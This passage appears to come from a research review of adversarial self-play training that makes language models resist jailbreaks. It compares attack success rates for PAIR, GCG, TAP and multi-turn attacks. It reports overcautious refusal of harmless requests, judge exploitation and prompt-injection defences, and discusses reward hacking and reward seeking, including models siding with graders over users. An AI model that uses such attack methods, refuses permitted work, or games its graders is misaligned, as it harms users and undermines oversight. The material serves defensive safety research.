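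These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B after each kind of training. The last two versions keep the learning attacker and change something else.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker doesn't learn to succeed | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
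| No averaging of recent models | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training against an attacker that didn't learn achieved between 82% and 99% of the full method's improvement, depending on the test. Using a learning attacker still halved the remaining attack success rate on WildJailbreak, which matters if someone can try many prompts. The other two changes hurt results more. In the last version, the current models wrote the training prompts and answers, rather than a moving average of recent models. Averaging makes the opponent change less abruptly, which reduces the instability that also affects robots trained against learning adversaries.

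All these tests use prompts written in advance, so they may understate the value of a learning attacker. The models in both studies also date from 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effects may differ in today's much larger models.

### New attacks on the finished models

Both groups also attacked each finished model with methods that search for a successful prompt. Liu and colleagues found that PAIR, in which another language model keeps revising a prompt, succeeded 10.8% of the time against their trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen, compared with 21.8% against the original. The success rate of AutoDAN, which optimises prompts automatically, fell from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. On the 7-billion-parameter version, its success rate fell from 88% to 80%. Self-RedTeam's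 training game lasts a single turn, so the defender did not practise against multi-turn attacks.

Paulus and colleagues used PAIR, a similar method called TAP, and GCG, which uses access to the model's internals to find often unreadable strings of text. They also tested AdvGame's own attacker, with ten attempts per request. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded.

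| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 9.7 |

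AdvGame's defenders did well against readable attacks that were not used in their training. But GCG succeeded more than twice as often as the attacker they had trained with, so testing them against only that attacker would have overstated their safety. These attacks adapt to each model, but none trains a new attacker by reinforcement learning, so the results are weaker evidence than the tests on Go programs.

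The comparison with fixed prompts is also incomplete. These two sets of results show how well adaptive training works against new attacks, but they don't include defenders trained on a fixed list of prompts or against AdvGame's non-learning attacker.

### Safety by refusing

A language model can avoid nearly every harmful answer by refusing everything, much as an overcautious robot can avoid falling by standing still. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless we also know how often the model refuses harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier method, LLM-LAT, which nearly eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B but reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered in one test from 92.4% to 0.4%.

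AdvGame also made Llama much less willing to answer WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests. Llama refused 1.2% of them before training and 30.1% afterwards. Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of compliance as slight, which fits Qwen better, since its refusals rose from zero to 5.6%. On XSTest, whose harmless requests merely resemble harmful ones, Llama became slightly more willing to answer.

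The same method can also produce very different refusal rates. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama with Self-RedTeam's public code, it refused 27.2% of the disguised harmless requests. Liu and colleagues report 6.4% for their own version, and 47.2% for a version trained without private reasoning. Rankings of the two methods may therefore depend heavily on training details.

The mixture of training prompts matters too. *CHASE* (2026) trains its defender in two stages, the first of which uses about 800 harmful requests and about 800 rewrites that had already got past the model. Its reward there is

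0 if the model complies, and F + (1 − F)·Q if it refuses,

where F is a minimum reward for refusing and Q is the quality of the refusal. This stage includes no harmless prompts, so refusing everything costs the model nothing. A second stage of supervised training follows. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains a separate attacker and defender in turns, uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts instead.

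### What counts as an allowed attack?

The designer of a robot task can limit an adversary to a range of masses or forces. Text has no comparable scale, because changing one word can make a harmful request harmless, and rewording the whole request can leave its meaning the same.

AdvGame uses two substitutes for an allowed range. A judge checks that each rewrite keeps the intent of the original request, and a rewrite that fails this check can't win against one that passes. The second limit is a penalty for moving away from ρ₀, the attacker's original distribution over texts. If R(x) is the reward for attack x, and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best attacker against an unchanging defender chooses x with probability proportional to

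ρ₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β).

At AdvGame's setting of β = 0.1, an attack whose reward is 0.3 higher becomes about 20 times as likely relative to its original probability. But a string that the original model would almost never write can remain rare even if it works well. The attacks therefore stay readable and rarely resemble GCG's strings. As one would expect, AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam disappeared against GCG on Qwen, although both methods still cut GCG's success by more than half.

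### Attackers that repeat themselves

An attacker trained against an unchanging defender has little reason to vary its attacks. If tactic i succeeds with probability sᵢ and the attacker uses it with probability pᵢ, its average success is

Σ pᵢsᵢ, summed over i,

which is highest when it always uses the most successful tactic. Liu and colleagues observed this collapse when they trained an attacker against a frozen defender. A classification of its attacks into 35 tactics put 86.3% of them in a single category, even though the attacker had started from many different requests. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30%. The effective number of tactics, a measure that gives rarely used ones less weight, was 4.6 with self-play and 1.9 without.

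Self-play helps because the defender learns to resist a successful tactic, so repeating it stops working. The attacker may later return to old tactics, so *CoER* (2026) trains both sides against past opponents as well as current ones.

In robot experiments, researchers often had to restrain the adversary, but a language model that refuses readily can leave its attacker with no successes to learn from. To stop the defender from dominating, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains its attacker on a curriculum before training the two models together.

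It uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and, like other policy-gradient methods, learns nothing when they all earn the same reward. If an attack works 1% of the time and each comparison uses eight attempts, all eight will fail about 92% of the time (0.99⁸), so the attacker would learn nothing from most comparisons. *CoER* gives its attacker successful examples to imitate first, partly because rewards for success are rare. Paulus and colleagues had to use a version of Llama with its refusals removed as the attacker, because the standard version wouldn't write attacks.

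### A judge that both sides can exploit

A simulator can check directly whether a robot has fallen, but with language models a judge has to label each answer as harmful or not, and either the attacker or the defender can gain from the judge's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe answer to every prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero and that unsafe answers score below zero. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything, so the two would not be at an equilibrium. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge, so a harmful answer that the judge wrongly scores as safe still satisfies the proof. In practice, the training game also adds other rewards and may not reach an equilibrium.

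Paulus and colleagues argue that an attacker rewarded whenever the defender does badly can exploit another loophole by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The maze adversary does something similar when it walls off the exit. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting a helpful answer to a harmful request, or a refusal of a harmless one, so gibberish earns it little.

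AdvGame's judge compares two answers and picks the better one. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score each answer separately, the rewards recorded during training looked better, but attacks on HarmBench succeeded three times as often. They see this as evidence that separate scores are easier to exploit. The training rewards alone aren't enough to establish this, because they came from different judges. Less accurate scores could also have weakened training without either model exploiting them.

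Liu and colleagues checked for exploitation of the training judge by evaluating with other judges. Qwen2.5-7B trained with one judge was also rated safer by another, and the search attacks used judges not used in training. This makes it unlikely that the gains came only from exploiting the training judge, though different judges can make the same mistakes.

The choice of judge also makes published figures hard to compare. Liu and colleagues report that 86.4% of WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-7B, while Paulus and colleagues report 69.6%. The second group had GPT-4o judge whether answers were harmful, not whether the model had refused. That probably explains at least part of the gap, which is larger than the difference between some training methods.

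### Instructions hidden in data

In a prompt injection, an attacker indirectly targets a model by hiding instructions in something the model reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. The success of these attacks can be easier to judge, because a test can check whether the model carried out the planted task and whether it still completed the user's.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives its attacker both results as feedback. It first uses a trained attacker to collect successful examples, then trains the defender by adversarial reinforcement learning. *CoER* keeps training both sides against each other, then uses stored attackers to find remaining weaknesses and produce examples to correct them.

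*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests finished defences more strictly, by using reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each version of a model, defended or not. Each attacker has only 1.5 billion parameters, so a defence that stops it might still fail against a stronger one.

### Does varied training favour reward seeking?

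More varied training should make it harder for a defender to rely on the quirks of one attack, but it may also favour another shortcut, learning which responses the judge scores highly.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward seeking from reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, even if it has no concept of a reward. A model seeks reward when it reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly. A model that decides not to cheat on a programming test because the grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it. It behaves well, but it may have no reason to when nobody is grading.

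*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward seeking more likely. If a language model trains for 1,000 episodes in a single environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward in all of them. If the episodes are spread evenly across 100 environments, each local trick can earn reward in at most ten, while a strategy that works everywhere, such as reward seeking, can still earn it in all 1,000. In the mathematical model, reward seeking can come to dominate with diverse enough training, even if it is very rare at first.

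*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a way to quantify such arguments. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the paper tests it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

The argument could apply to defenders trained against changing attackers. The prompts vary, but the same judge scores every answer, so learning to predict the judge would help against every attacker. Learning to recognise harmful requests would too, and the argument doesn't establish which skill training would favour.

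Direct evidence of reward seeking is mixed and comes from other kinds of training. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning that its grader wanted one thing and its users another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempted replication with the open model Olmo 3 that found no such effect. The two models were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward.
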